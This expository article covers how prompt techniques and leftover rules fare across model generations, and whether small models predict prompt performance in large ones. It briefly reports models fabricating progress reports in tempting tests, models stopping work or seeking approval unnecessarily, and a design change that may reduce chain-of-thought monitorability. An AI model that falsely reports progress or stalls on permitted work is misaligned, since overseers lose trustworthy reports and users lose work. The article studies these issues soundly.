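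A change in design could also reduce the need for written steps. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. Making *m* passes increases the longest chain of calculations before the model writes anything from *L* to *m* × *L*, without adding parameters. The gain from chain-of-thought could therefore shrink in such a model for a reason unrelated to size or training data.

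## Detailed instructions, assigned roles and rules written for earlier models

Asking for step-by-step reasoning does little for a model that already reasons before it answers. The rules, roles and reminders that developers add to prompts to make up for a model's weaknesses can likewise become redundant with a newer model, and some start to do harm. Developers often leave them in place when they switch models, especially in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before every conversation.

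### What the additions were for

Developers had good reasons for writing long prompts. Anthropic's older guide *Be clear & direct* advised users to give "as much context and detail as possible", including any specific rules for the task. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* later reported significant gains from following the practices it lists.

Developers write rules to prevent errors they have seen or fear. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, its coding agent, it gave the model strong instructions to avoid the worst outcomes, such as deleted files. In the system prompt, it also told the model to write no comments in its code by default, because older models' comments were often incorrect. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company knew that such rules would be wrong for some requests and accepted the trade-off.

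A role, such as "You are an experienced tax lawyer", sets the style of the answer, and many users hope it also makes the answer more expert. That hope is most reasonable with a base model, whose continuation may be more accurate if an expert seems to have written the text so far. In the French translation tests of 2021, mentioning a "masterful French translator" helped GPT-3 Babbage but made almost no difference to the larger Curie. The hint is less useful for a model trained to answer as a knowledgeable assistant.

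Repeating an instruction helps when a model might overlook it. Anthropic found that earlier Claude models sometimes needed to see an instruction more than once, or were more likely to follow it near the end of a long prompt than at the start. If a model overlooks an instruction 20% of the time, and overlooks each copy independently, a second copy cuts failures to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the model overlooks it only 1% of the time, a second copy can prevent at most one failure in a hundred. The model may also take the repetition as a sign that the instruction matters more than the others.

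### How a useful rule becomes harmful

The invented prompts below are for an assistant on a public library's website. The library added the rule about opinions after an earlier model insulted a local author's novel, and the rule about card numbers because that model repeatedly failed to ask for them.

- **Older prompt:** "You are a world-class librarian with 30 years of experience. NEVER give opinions about books. ALWAYS ask for the visitor's card number before helping. Remember: ask for the card number FIRST."
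- **Newer prompt:** "You answer questions from visitors to a public library's website. If a request concerns the visitor's own account, ask for their card number, because you need it to find the account. You can recommend books, but don't disparage authors."

| Visitor's request | Older prompt, model that follows it loosely | Older prompt, model that follows it closely | Newer prompt, model that follows it closely |
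|---|---|---|---|
| Renew my loans | Sometimes forgets to ask for the card number | Asks for the card number | Asks for the card number |
| When do you close on Saturday? | Gives the closing time | Asks for the card number | Gives the closing time |
| What would a nine-year-old who loves whales enjoy? | Suggests two books | Asks for the card number, then declines to recommend anything | Suggests two books |

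The older prompt worked fairly well because the earlier model did not follow it when it made no sense. A model that follows it closely handles renewals better but fails at the other two requests. The repeated reminder makes these failures more likely, and the role may lead the model to answer a child's question in a cataloguer's language.

A simple formula shows when a rule is worth keeping. Suppose that *e* is the share of requests on which the model would go wrong without the rule and the rule would prevent the error. On another share, *w*, the model would have been right and the rule leads it astray. If the model obeys the rule with probability *c*, then

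gain = *c* × (*e* − *w*)

With *e* = 15%, *w* = 5% and *c* = 70%, the rule adds 7 points. For a newer model with *e* = 2%, *w* = 5% and *c* = 98%, it subtracts 2.9 points. If only *c* had changed, the gain would have risen to 9.8 points. The rule becomes harmful because the newer model rarely makes the error it was written to prevent, and following the rule more often then increases the damage. The formula assumes that the model follows the rule equally often where it helps and where it harms, so it makes the rule look worse than it is for a model that can tell when the rule does not apply.

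### A rule against common sense

In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) compared a restrictive prompt with two simpler ones, testing three OpenAI models on grade-school maths problems. One simple prompt contained only the problem, and the other added a request to think step by step. The restrictive prompt called the model a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", required it to show all its arithmetic, and forbade it to use common sense or outside knowledge. The table shows the number of correct answers.

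| Model | Problems | Problem only | Step by step | Role and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 86 | 91 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88 | 93 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 1,238 | 1,269 | 1,238 |

Khan calls this pattern the "Prompting Inversion", because the rules prompt scored 4 points higher than the step-by-step prompt on GPT-4o but 2.4 points lower on the full test with GPT-5. The lead on GPT-4o is not statistically significant. Khan reports four problems that only the rules prompt solved, which accounts for the whole difference in the totals, so the prompts disagreed on only those four. If the two prompts were equally good, all four would favour the same prompt one time in eight. The loss on GPT-5 is significant, because a difference of 31 problems out of 1,317 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, even on the least favourable assumption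 about which problems each prompt missed.

Compared with giving the problem alone, the rules added 9 points on GPT-4o and nothing on GPT-5. They did worse only than the simpler prompt. Khan ran each problem once per prompt and did not test the parts of the third prompt separately, so the role, the ban on common sense or the required format could have caused the difference.

Khan argues that the ban stopped GPT-4o from adding assumptions but made GPT-5 too literal. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests will not come. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice and got $18 instead of $24. With the rules, it followed the wording and answered correctly. GPT-5 reportedly refused to work out a lemonade stand's takings because "at the same price" might mean the same total instead of the same price per cup.

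This explanation is based on very few cases. Khan classified only three errors that GPT-5 made under the rules, and did not classify the 79 errors from the full test. In two of the four examples meant to show the rules helping GPT-4o, the model answered correctly under both prompts. In an example about the ages of phones, GPT-5's quoted working leads to 15, but the paper lists its answer as 12.

It is also unclear which model produced the answers Khan attributes to GPT-5. Khan reports using a version dated October 2024 and a temperature of 0, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and did not let users set its temperature.

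### Expert roles, threats and tips

In *Playing Pretend* (2025), the Wharton group that tested chain-of-thought prompting also tested roles, giving six models difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects including science, engineering and law. Telling a model it was an expert in the question's subject did not significantly change its accuracy, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Making it an expert in the wrong field also made little difference, though it sometimes lowered the score. Roles with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler, generally made the models less accurate.

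These results suggest that a role can suppress a model's knowledge more easily than add to it. Telling a model it is an expert doesn't help if it already answers as well as it can, but imitating a toddler can involve giving worse answers. The tests measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether roles help with tone or level of detail.

Some users also promise a model a tip or threaten it. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in May 2025 that models tend to do better under threat. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you – but will you care?* (2025), the Wharton group found that neither generally had a significant effect on scores. A model did better or worse on some individual questions, but the researchers could not predict which ones. Part of that variation is probably chance, because testing each of 198 questions separately at the usual 5% level would flag about ten even if the threat had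 no effect.

### Coding prompts on older and newer models

The study of ageing prompts by Rudyk and colleagues is more useful than Khan's for comparing models, because it covers models from three developers. The researchers ran every prompt three times on each model, which produced 19,620 outputs. They dropped 23 of the 218 coding tasks because at least one output for each contained no usable code, leaving 195. The table shows how many of these each model solved with a plain prompt, averaged over the three runs, and how many more or fewer it solved with each technique.

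| Model | Plain prompt | Two examples | Step by step | Examples of right and wrong reasoning | Steps written as code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
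| Mistral Large, 123 billion | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |

GPT-4o gained much less from ordinary examples than GPT-3.5 had, but slightly more from examples of right and wrong reasoning. Qwen2 did worse with both kinds of example, and the benefit appeared only in Qwen2.5, so the Qwen models did not simply keep their gains, as Rudyk and colleagues suggest they did. Mistral Large, which differs from its predecessor in both size and training, no longer benefited from step-by-step prompts but still benefited from examples.

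Rudyk and colleagues suggest that newer GPT models have increasingly internalised what elaborate prompts used to provide. If GPT-4o had internalised the benefit of examples, its score with a plain prompt should have risen towards the 90 tasks that GPT-3.5 solved with examples, but it rose by only one task. GPT-4o seems to have become less responsive to the examples without internalising what they provided. The explanation fits Mistral Large better, since its score with a plain prompt is higher than any the smaller Mistral reached with help.

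The size of the GPT result is also uncertain. The study repeats part of an earlier one by other researchers, who had run GPT-4o on the same tasks. On the 195 tasks that remained, the earlier researchers found that examples raised GPT-4o's success rate from 47.7% to 51.6%, a gain of 3.9 points. Rudyk and colleagues got 42.3% and 43.6%, a gain of 1.3. The two gains differ by 2.6 points, almost as much as the 3.1-point fall in the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. With the earlier estimate, that fall would be only about 0.5 points. Rudyk and colleagues' study includes no significance tests.

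### Telling large models to be brief

An added instruction can also affect large models more than small ones. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 benchmark problems and identified 115 (7.7%) on which small models did better than large ones. Hakim then tested three small and four large models on these problems with three prompts.

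| Prompt | Small models, % correct | Large models, % correct | Small models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.4 | 40.2 | 44.2 |
| Brief answer | 81.3 | 66.5 | 14.8 |
| Final answer only | 69.5 | 61.7 | 7.8 |

Asking for brief answers added 26.3 points to the large models' score and shortened their typical response from 197 tokens to 78. Hakim concludes that writing at length leads large models to make mistakes on these problems. Banning explanations helped less than asking for brief answers, so some working was still useful.

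Even with the brief prompt, the large models remained well behind the small ones overall. They overtook them on only two of the five benchmarks, and those two contributed just 13 maths and 11 science problems. Two of the four models classed as large, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, fall below the study's own cut-off of 70 billion. Hakim acknowledges that the chosen large models were unusually prone to overelaborate, which makes the reduction in the gap an upper bound.

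Hakim's choice of problems also inflates the benefit. Any change of prompt makes a model get some questions right that it had missed and miss some that it had got right. Hakim selected these problems because large models failed on them, so most of the changes can only be improvements. Hakim did not report what brevity does to the other 92.3% of problems. A gain of 26.3 points on 7.7% of the problems raises the overall average by 2 points, and a loss of 2.2 points on the rest would cancel it.

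Some of the improvement may come from answer format. In the multiple-choice tests, the standard prompt did not explain how to answer, while the brief one asked for a letter and one sentence. The program marked a response wrong if it could not find a clear choice. On the reading test, the standard prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and the brief prompt did not reduce the small models' lead. Format is less likely to explain the improvement on the maths problems, since neither prompt specified how to present the final number.

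Hakim suspects that large models are wordy because human raters rewarded thorough answers in post-training. If so, developers can change this, and some already have. GPT-5.6 is more concise by default than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns that general instructions such as "Be concise" can now make its answers too short. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises developers to reconsider such instructions again for GPT-6.2 Astra.

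The advice varies even among one company's models. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 5 writes longer responses than earlier models and needs an explicit request to be concise. Claude Fable 5.1 writes fewer progress updates while it works, so Anthropic tells developers to remove instructions that ask for brief updates.

### What developers removed from their own prompts

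The most striking reports about newer models come from the companies that make them. These companies have far more usage data than outside researchers, but they also have products to sell, and they rarely publish enough detail for others to check the results.

In July 2026, Anthropic said it had cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. It did not publish the scores or the number of tests. The company had found conflicting instructions within single requests, such as to document code as appropriate and to add no comments. The models usually worked out what the user wanted, but resolving the conflict took effort. Longer prompts are more prone to this problem because the number of pairs of instructions that could conflict grows quickly, from 45 among 10 instructions to 1,225 among 50.

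The new prompt replaces the ban on comments with an instruction to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code. A function added to a heavily commented scientific program would now be commented like the functions around it, whereas the old rule would have left it without comments. The new instruction depends on the model's judgement, and a model that follows it will also copy the poor commenting in a badly commented file.

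Anthropic also removed examples of how to use tools, because it found that they limited what newer models tried. It now prefers to make the tools themselves clearer. A to-do list that accepts only "pending", "in progress" and "completed" already shows the model how to use it. Anthropic moved some of the old text instead of deleting it, so the result does not show that the model needs only a fifth of the guidance. The instructions for reviewing code, for example, went into a "skill", a set of instructions that the model loads only when a task needs them.

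An unchanged score on coding tests also doesn't show that every deleted rule was unnecessary, because some of the rules guarded against rare disasters. If a model deletes no files by mistake in 300 test runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that runs thousands of times a day would cause damage regularly. Rules against rare but serious errors need tests designed to provoke those errors.

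OpenAI reported that shorter system prompts raised GPT-5.6's scores by roughly 10 to 15% in a sample of its internal coding tests, while reducing token use by 41 to 66% and cost by 33 to 67%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and tells developers to check them on their own tasks. It does not give the number of runs, the original scores, or whether the score gains are percentages or percentage points.

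Much of the saving in tokens may come directly from the shorter prompt. An agent usually processes its system prompt again at every step, so cutting the prompt from 10,000 tokens to 2,000 saves 320,000 tokens over 40 steps, even if the model behaves as before. The higher scores are more interesting, because they suggest that the extra text was hurting performance. However, the lean versions had fewer repeated instructions, fewer examples and simpler tool descriptions, and the published figures do not separate the effects of these changes.

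Other guides describe particular ways in which old instructions misfire:

- **Process instructions.** OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends starting from a fresh baseline, with the smallest prompt that still meets the product's requirements. Older prompts often prescribe every step because earlier models lost track, and with GPT-5.5 this can produce mechanical answers.
- **Emphasis.** Anthropic's guide warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may overuse a tool if the prompt contains phrases such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool". It recommends plain wording instead.
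- **Repetition.** With GPT-5.6, repeating "ask first" can make the model request approval for safe, expected actions.
- **Old skill files.** Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse.
- **Requests to show reasoning.** The Fable 5 guide also warns that asking the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer can trigger a refusal, after which an older model may take over the request.

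OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions more reliably than its predecessors but is also more sensitive to instructions in skills and other files. Unclear or conflicting guidance in those files can make it stop work early. OpenAI strongly recommends checking the files, telling the model that the user's instructions take priority, and asking it to quote the passage that made it pause.

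### What new models still need to be told

In the same guides, these companies still ask developers to state the goal, the conditions for success and the limits on what the model may do. Even a more capable model cannot infer a company's refund policy, or which actions its owner has authorised. This information remains useful as models improve, because it does not compensate for a weakness in the model.

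It also helps to explain the reason for a rule. Anthropic's general guide, which covers models up to Fable 5.2, gives the example of a ban on ellipses, which works better if the prompt explains that a speech program will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce them. The explanation also lets the model avoid other symbols that would cause the same problem. In the library prompt, the reason for requesting a card number likewise helps the model identify when it does not need one.

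Firm rules are still useful where the developer wants no exceptions. OpenAI advises reserving words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for safety rules, required fields and actions that must not happen, and using conditions for matters of judgement. Its guide to GPT-5.6 includes a short policy that lets the model make requested local changes without asking but requires confirmation for purchases and destructive actions. Anthropic also recommends explicit boundaries for Fable 5, which occasionally does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email.

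In another case, Anthropic tested Fable 5, a new model, on long tasks designed to tempt it into false progress reports. Adding an instruction to check each claim against the results of its actions nearly eliminated the fabrications. This evidence is also internal, without published rates, but it shows why deleting instructions as a general policy would be a mistake.

Anthropic still recommends roles and says even a one-sentence role can focus a model's behaviour and tone. OpenAI suggests short personality descriptions for customer-facing products. Neither recommendation conflicts with the Wharton results, which were about accuracy on exam questions. A role can specify the readers and the level of formality, even if it doesn't give the model any knowledge of physics.

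The advice on examples is less consistent. Anthropic's July article reports that examples of tool use restrict its newest models, but its general guide calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and says they improve accuracy. The task may explain the difference. An example of a finished report shows the model what format the user wants, whereas an example of a search may keep it from trying a better search. OpenAI advises developers using GPT-5.6 to keep examples that express a product requirement or correct a fault they have measured.

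New models also have new faults, and developers write new rules to correct them. *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026) notes an added instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The commentary describes it as a quick fix for a habit that Anthropic either could not easily train out of the model or noticed too late. A later model may not have the habit, and this rule will then also be outdated.

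OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 contains several long prompts of this kind. One addresses the model's tendency to propose a next step and wait for confirmation, and in a single paragraph it twice tells the model to "persist". This repetition seems to conflict with OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6 to state each instruction once. Another prompt gives four rules for writing code, covering when to reuse existing functions, when to add tests, and how to keep the code readable.

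To find out which instructions still help, developers can start with a prompt that works, remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and repeat the same tests after each change, as OpenAI recommends. If they removed everything at once, the gain from dropping harmful rules could partly hide the loss of a useful one. Anthropic advises developers to treat a technique described for one model as measured only on that model, and to test it again before using it on another.

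## Using small models to predict what will work in large ones

Testing every prompt on every new model is slow, and on the largest models it is expensive. Many researchers and developers therefore test on a small, inexpensive model and assume that the results also hold for the large one. They may assume that the ranking of several prompts or the size of a gain will stay the same, or they may fit a curve to results from many weaker models and extend it to stronger ones.

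A ranking can carry over even when the gain does not, as in these invented scores.

| Prompt | Small model, % correct | Gain | Large model, % correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 40 | | 84 | |
| Question with technical terms defined | 46 | +6 | 86 | +2 |
| Question with three solved examples | 55 | +15 | 87 | +3 |

The prompts rank in the same order on both models, so a developer who chooses the best prompt on the small model also gets the best one for the large model. But the gain is 15 points on the small model and only 3 on the large one. If the examples quadruple the cost of each request, they might be worth paying for at 15 points but not at 3. A developer who relies on the small model's results could therefore make a bad decision even though the ranking is correct.

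### Choosing between wordings of one question

*S2LPP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small and large models prefer the same wording. The first task used facts about people, places and other subjects, grouped by type, such as place of birth. For each type, ChatGPT wrote ten versions of the question with a gap for the name, such as "What is the birthplace of [X]?". A model's preferred wording was the version that gave the highest accuracy. In the second task, inference, models judged whether one statement follows from another, such as whether Google owns YouTube if Google bought it.

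The 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models preferred the same wording for all three types of fact in the smaller dataset, and for inference. On the larger dataset, which has 41 types of fact, Cheng and colleagues compared nine models with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The models preferred the same wording as GPT-3.5 for 25 to 36 of the types. By chance, a model would match on about four, or somewhat more if some of ChatGPT's suggested wordings were plainly better than others. Larger models did not consistently agree more with GPT-3.5. The 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model matched it on 36 types, and the 33-billion-parameter version on only 28.

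Cheng and colleagues then used fourteen models to choose wordings for GPT-3.5. Each model tried the ten candidate wordings on 100 questions, and GPT-3.5 answered the remaining questions using the wording that model chose. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy, in percent, with the wording chosen by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Wording given to GPT-3.5 | Facts, 3 types | Facts, 41 types | Inference |
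|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all candidates | 17.1 | 61.9 | 57.0 |
| ChatGPT's first suggestion | 19.3 | 64.6 | 55.0 |
| Written by people | 23.0 | 61.1 | 56.8 |
| Chosen by Llama 2 | 26.1 | 67.6 | 58.7 |
| Chosen by GPT-3.5 itself | 27.8 | 71.3 | 64.0 |

The study measures success by dividing the score for the small model's choice by the score for GPT-3.5's own choice, which gives 94%, 95% and 92%. These figures are flattering, because the average candidate would already keep 62%, 87% and 89%. A stricter measure counts only the improvement over the average:

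(score with small model's choice − average) / (score with GPT-3.5's choice − average)

By this measure, Llama 2 recovered 84% and 61% of the possible benefit on the two sets of facts, but only 25% on inference.

The method takes little computation. Choosing among ten wordings took about 10 minutes per type of fact on four graphics processors with a model of about 7 billion parameters, and about 30 minutes with a model of 13 billion. In another experiment, small models chose sets of worked examples for GPT-3.5 to use on grade-school maths, which cut the computation needed to choose them by 60%. GPT-3.5 scored between 77.6% and 79.4% with these examples, compared with 79.8% with examples chosen by the earlier method. Cheng and colleagues do not report a score for randomly chosen examples, so it is unclear how much the small models' choices contributed.

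The main experiments compare ordinary English wordings of a single request for a fact, not different methods. Agreement on the clearest wording is little evidence of whether a large model needs examples or benefits from being asked to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 was also the only target model, and it is now several generations old.

Even when prompts differ only in wording, models' agreement on which is best may depend on how natural the wording is. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models' rankings of prompts agreed only weakly, at 0.238 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). In another study from that year, the best templates for few-shot prompts did not carry over from one model to another, even within the same family. Cheng and colleagues note that those templates were rigid and structured, whereas their own prompts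 were ordinary questions. They suspect that models agree on ordinary questions because the models learned from similar text in pre-training. If so, small models can predict which phrasing will work in large ones better than they can predict which labels, separators and layout will.

### Moving optimised prompts between models

Prompt optimisers, which are programs that search automatically for better prompts, are a harder test of a proxy because they can add whole paragraphs of advice instead of rephrasing one sentence. GEPA, for example, has a language model read the record of its attempts, work out what went wrong and rewrite the instructions. It keeps a pool of promising prompts, including some that are best on only a few problems.

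In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) optimised prompts on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and then used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger OpenAI model. The table shows the gains in points over simple starting prompts.

| Task | Qwen3, its own prompts | GPT-4.1 Mini, Qwen3's prompts | GPT-4.1 Mini, its own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from several documents | +20.0 | +27.7 | +31.0 |
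| Checking claims against several documents | +17.0 | +8.3 | +5.3 |
| Getting help from another model without revealing private details | +11.0 | +11.5 | +15.9 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | +4.7 | +3.3 | +10.0 |
| Mixed maths problems | +3.3 | +1.1 | +5.9 |
| Following precise instructions | +1.7 | +2.0 | +4.9 |
| Average | +9.6 | +9.0 | +12.2 |

Prompts optimised on Qwen3 gave GPT-4.1 Mini about three-quarters of the average gain it got from prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. More than half of the gain from Qwen3's prompts came from one task, answering questions from several documents. On the two maths tests and on following instructions, Qwen3's prompts gave GPT-4.1 Mini only 19 to 41% of the gain from direct optimisation. Results on Qwen3, the smaller model, also only partly predicted where better prompts would help GPT-4.1 Mini. When each model used its own prompts, the document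 questions improved most on both, but claim checking improved by 17.0 points on Qwen3 and only 5.3 on GPT-4.1 Mini, while competition maths improved by 4.7 and 10.0 points respectively.

The instructions that carried over best are probably more about the task than about the model. GPT-4.1 Mini's own prompt for the document questions, for instance, includes the advice that the first search usually finds only part of the answer and the second should look for what is missing. This is useful to any model that does not already work this way.

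Later experiments had mixed results. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and a few did worse than the starting prompt. *APO-DD* (2026) describes two optimised systems for separating conversations that overlap in a chat log. Both helped the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, but on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, one helped in nearly every set-up and the other mostly lowered the score.

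*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that optimised system prompts transferred poorly from one model to another on a difficult inference test with 400 questions. On average, another model's prompt lowered accuracy by 1.4% and left about 90% of the receiving model's answers unchanged. The prompts had corrected specific errors made by the model they were optimised for, and the other models mostly did not make those errors.

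Models also respond differently to the optimisers themselves. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers on eight models, starting every model from the same one-sentence instruction to find the best move. The score rose, stayed the same or fell depending on the optimiser and the model. An optimiser that works well on the proxy may therefore do little for the large model, even if the developer reruns it on that model.

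A prompt can greatly improve one model's results by fixing a fault that other models don't have. In the chess tests, the share of illegal moves under the starting instruction ranged from zero to 9% across models, partly because some models formatted their answers badly. A stern paragraph about formatting might gain the worst of these models several points but only distract the others.

The choice of proxy also matters, and a larger one is not necessarily better. In an experiment reported in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), researchers shortened few-shot prompts as far as they could for each of six models, then tested the shortened prompts on the other five. Prompts shortened on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 worked on all five, with an average accuracy of 96.7%, but the prompt shortened on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 worked on none.

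Few of these experiments isolate the effect of size, since most move prompts between model families. One exception is *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), in which researchers trained a model to write prompts that help Gemini 2.5 Flash complete sequences of brackets. The prompts raised scores from 42.5% to 47.5% on the smaller Flash-Lite and from 72.5% to 80% on the larger Pro. Flash itself reached 91%, more than Pro. This was only one task, but it suggests that prompts written for one model can help other sizes in the same family and still suit one size much better than another.

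### Forecasting gains from many models

A researcher can fit a curve to results from many models instead of relying on one small model. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) does this with 77 public base models from 21 families. Parameter count and training computation are hard to compare across families because some developers train much better models with the same computation. Ruan and colleagues instead used the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills.

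These scores tend to rise and fall together. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, reduced them to three combined measures that accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first is roughly general ability, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming. If *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ are a model's values on these measures and *Y* is the share of questions it gets right with a given prompt, the fitted formula is usually

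ln(*Y* / (1 − *Y*)) = *β*₁*A*₁ + *β*₂*A*₂ + *β*₃*A*₃ + *α*

The left side makes *Y* follow an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Fitting the formula to measured scores gives *β*₁, *β*₂, *β*₃ and *α*. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to scores without a method and another to scores with it, then used the gap between the curves to forecast the method's gain.

Within one family, the three measures rise steadily with the logarithm of training computation, so the curves can also be written in terms of computation. For Llama 2 on grade-school maths, with *C* in units of 10²¹ operations, they are:

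- Direct answers: ln(*Y* / (1 − *Y*)) = 1.09 log₁₀ *C* − 4.77
- Chain-of-thought: ln(*Y* / (1 − *Y*)) = 2.04 log₁₀ *C* − 5.53
- Chain-of-thought with a vote among five answers: ln(*Y* / (1 − *Y*)) = 2.19 log₁₀ *C* − 5.74

The table shows what these formulas predict for hypothetical Llama 2 models. Training the real ones took between 0.84 × 10²³ and 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

| Training operations | Direct, % correct | Chain-of-thought, % correct | Gain from chain-of-thought | Further gain from voting |
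|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| 10²³ | 7.0 | 19.0 | +12.0 | +1.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18.2 | 64.3 | +46.1 | +5.3 |
| 10²⁵ | 39.9 | 93.3 | +53.4 | +2.1 |
| 10²⁶ | 66.4 | 99.1 | +32.7 | +0.4 |

Two smooth curves can produce a gain from chain-of-thought that appears, grows and then fades. Someone who tested only the smallest model would conclude that the method is useless, even though the curves predict a large benefit in larger models. The last two rows are extrapolations far beyond any Llama 2 model, so their values are only illustrative. The formulas also describe base models, whereas many models have since learned in post-training to write out steps without being asked.

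To test the forecasts, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models that had used no more training computation than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the scores of the other 30. They left grade-school maths out of the ability measures so that the inputs did not include the result being predicted. The forecasts followed the measured scores closely with and without each method. Their mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and result, was lower than for forecasts based on parameter count or training computation.

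The test was somewhat easier than it sounds because some of the 47 models were fairly capable. Two of them, Microsoft's Phi-2 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, scored over 56% on the MMLU knowledge exam, compared with 44% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The curves therefore had to extend less far in ability than in computation.

Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. They describe the forecasts as reasonable, but call those for direct answers "a bit off". A method's predicted gain is the difference between the forecasts with and without it, so an error in either one can distort the gain. For example, if the formula predicts 80% with the method and 30% without it, but the true scores are 80% and 40%, it overstates the gain by 10 points.

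The approach needs a varied set of models. Twelve carefully chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, but random selections did much worse, even with 20 models. Forecasts based on the training computation of a single model family were also unreliable. Ruan and colleagues tried this with Qwen1.5 and OPT on two tasks each, and for both families the forecast was accurate on one task and wrong on the other. Training data also affected the gain from chain-of-thought. The Phi models, trained partly on text written by other models, started to benefit at lower levels of computation, but their gain grew more slowly.

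### When forecasts for a task fail

When Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves, chain-of-thought and voting were already known to help large models. A developer with a new method and an unfamiliar task can't assume the method will help. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often task scores follow a predictable trend. They compared scores with model loss on 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable forecasts.

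Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit the expected formula. On the others, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much, showed no trend, or fell as the models got better at predicting text. Some of the jumps may come from how the tasks are scored, as with other abilities that seem to emerge suddenly, but that does not help someone who has to predict the score itself.

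The same task could also look predictable in one study and unpredictable in another. On a common-sense test, scores rose and fell across the first study's models but improved steadily across the second's. The first study gave its models fewer answer choices, among other differences. On a reading test, the first study found a trend, but the second did not because its models were too similar in loss, while the first study's covered a wider range.

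Even the text used to measure loss affected the results. On a test of answering questions in conversation, one training dataset looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

These results do not directly contradict those of Ruan and colleagues, whose S-shaped curve can fit some of the sudden jumps that Lourie and colleagues counted as irregular. Ruan and colleagues also predicted from several abilities instead of a single loss, and tested their forecasts about methods on only two benchmarks. Still, if most tasks in a standard collection do not follow a simple curve, forecasting a method's gain on an arbitrary task is risky, because the forecast depends on two such curves being right.

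### What to ask a small model

Small models have a good record of choosing between natural wordings of a simple question. They can also be used to find advice that helps a stronger model, if the advice explains the task and does not just correct the small model's tendencies. They have been poor predictors of how large a gain will be and of whether a prompt tuned closely to one model will suit another. The wording and optimiser experiments provide little evidence about choosing between different *methods*, such as examples and step-by-step reasoning. A single small model is least reliable for that choice, because a method may require an ability the small model lacks or compensate for a weakness the large model does not have.

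Testing a method at several model sizes is more informative than testing it at one, because it shows how the gain changes with size. In their 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues recommend using small models mainly to understand how behaviour changes with size, since exact forecasts magnify small errors. They trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters to compare two placements of the normalisation layer, a standard component. From these small models, they correctly identified which placement works better as models grow, a question that had taken the field years to settle.

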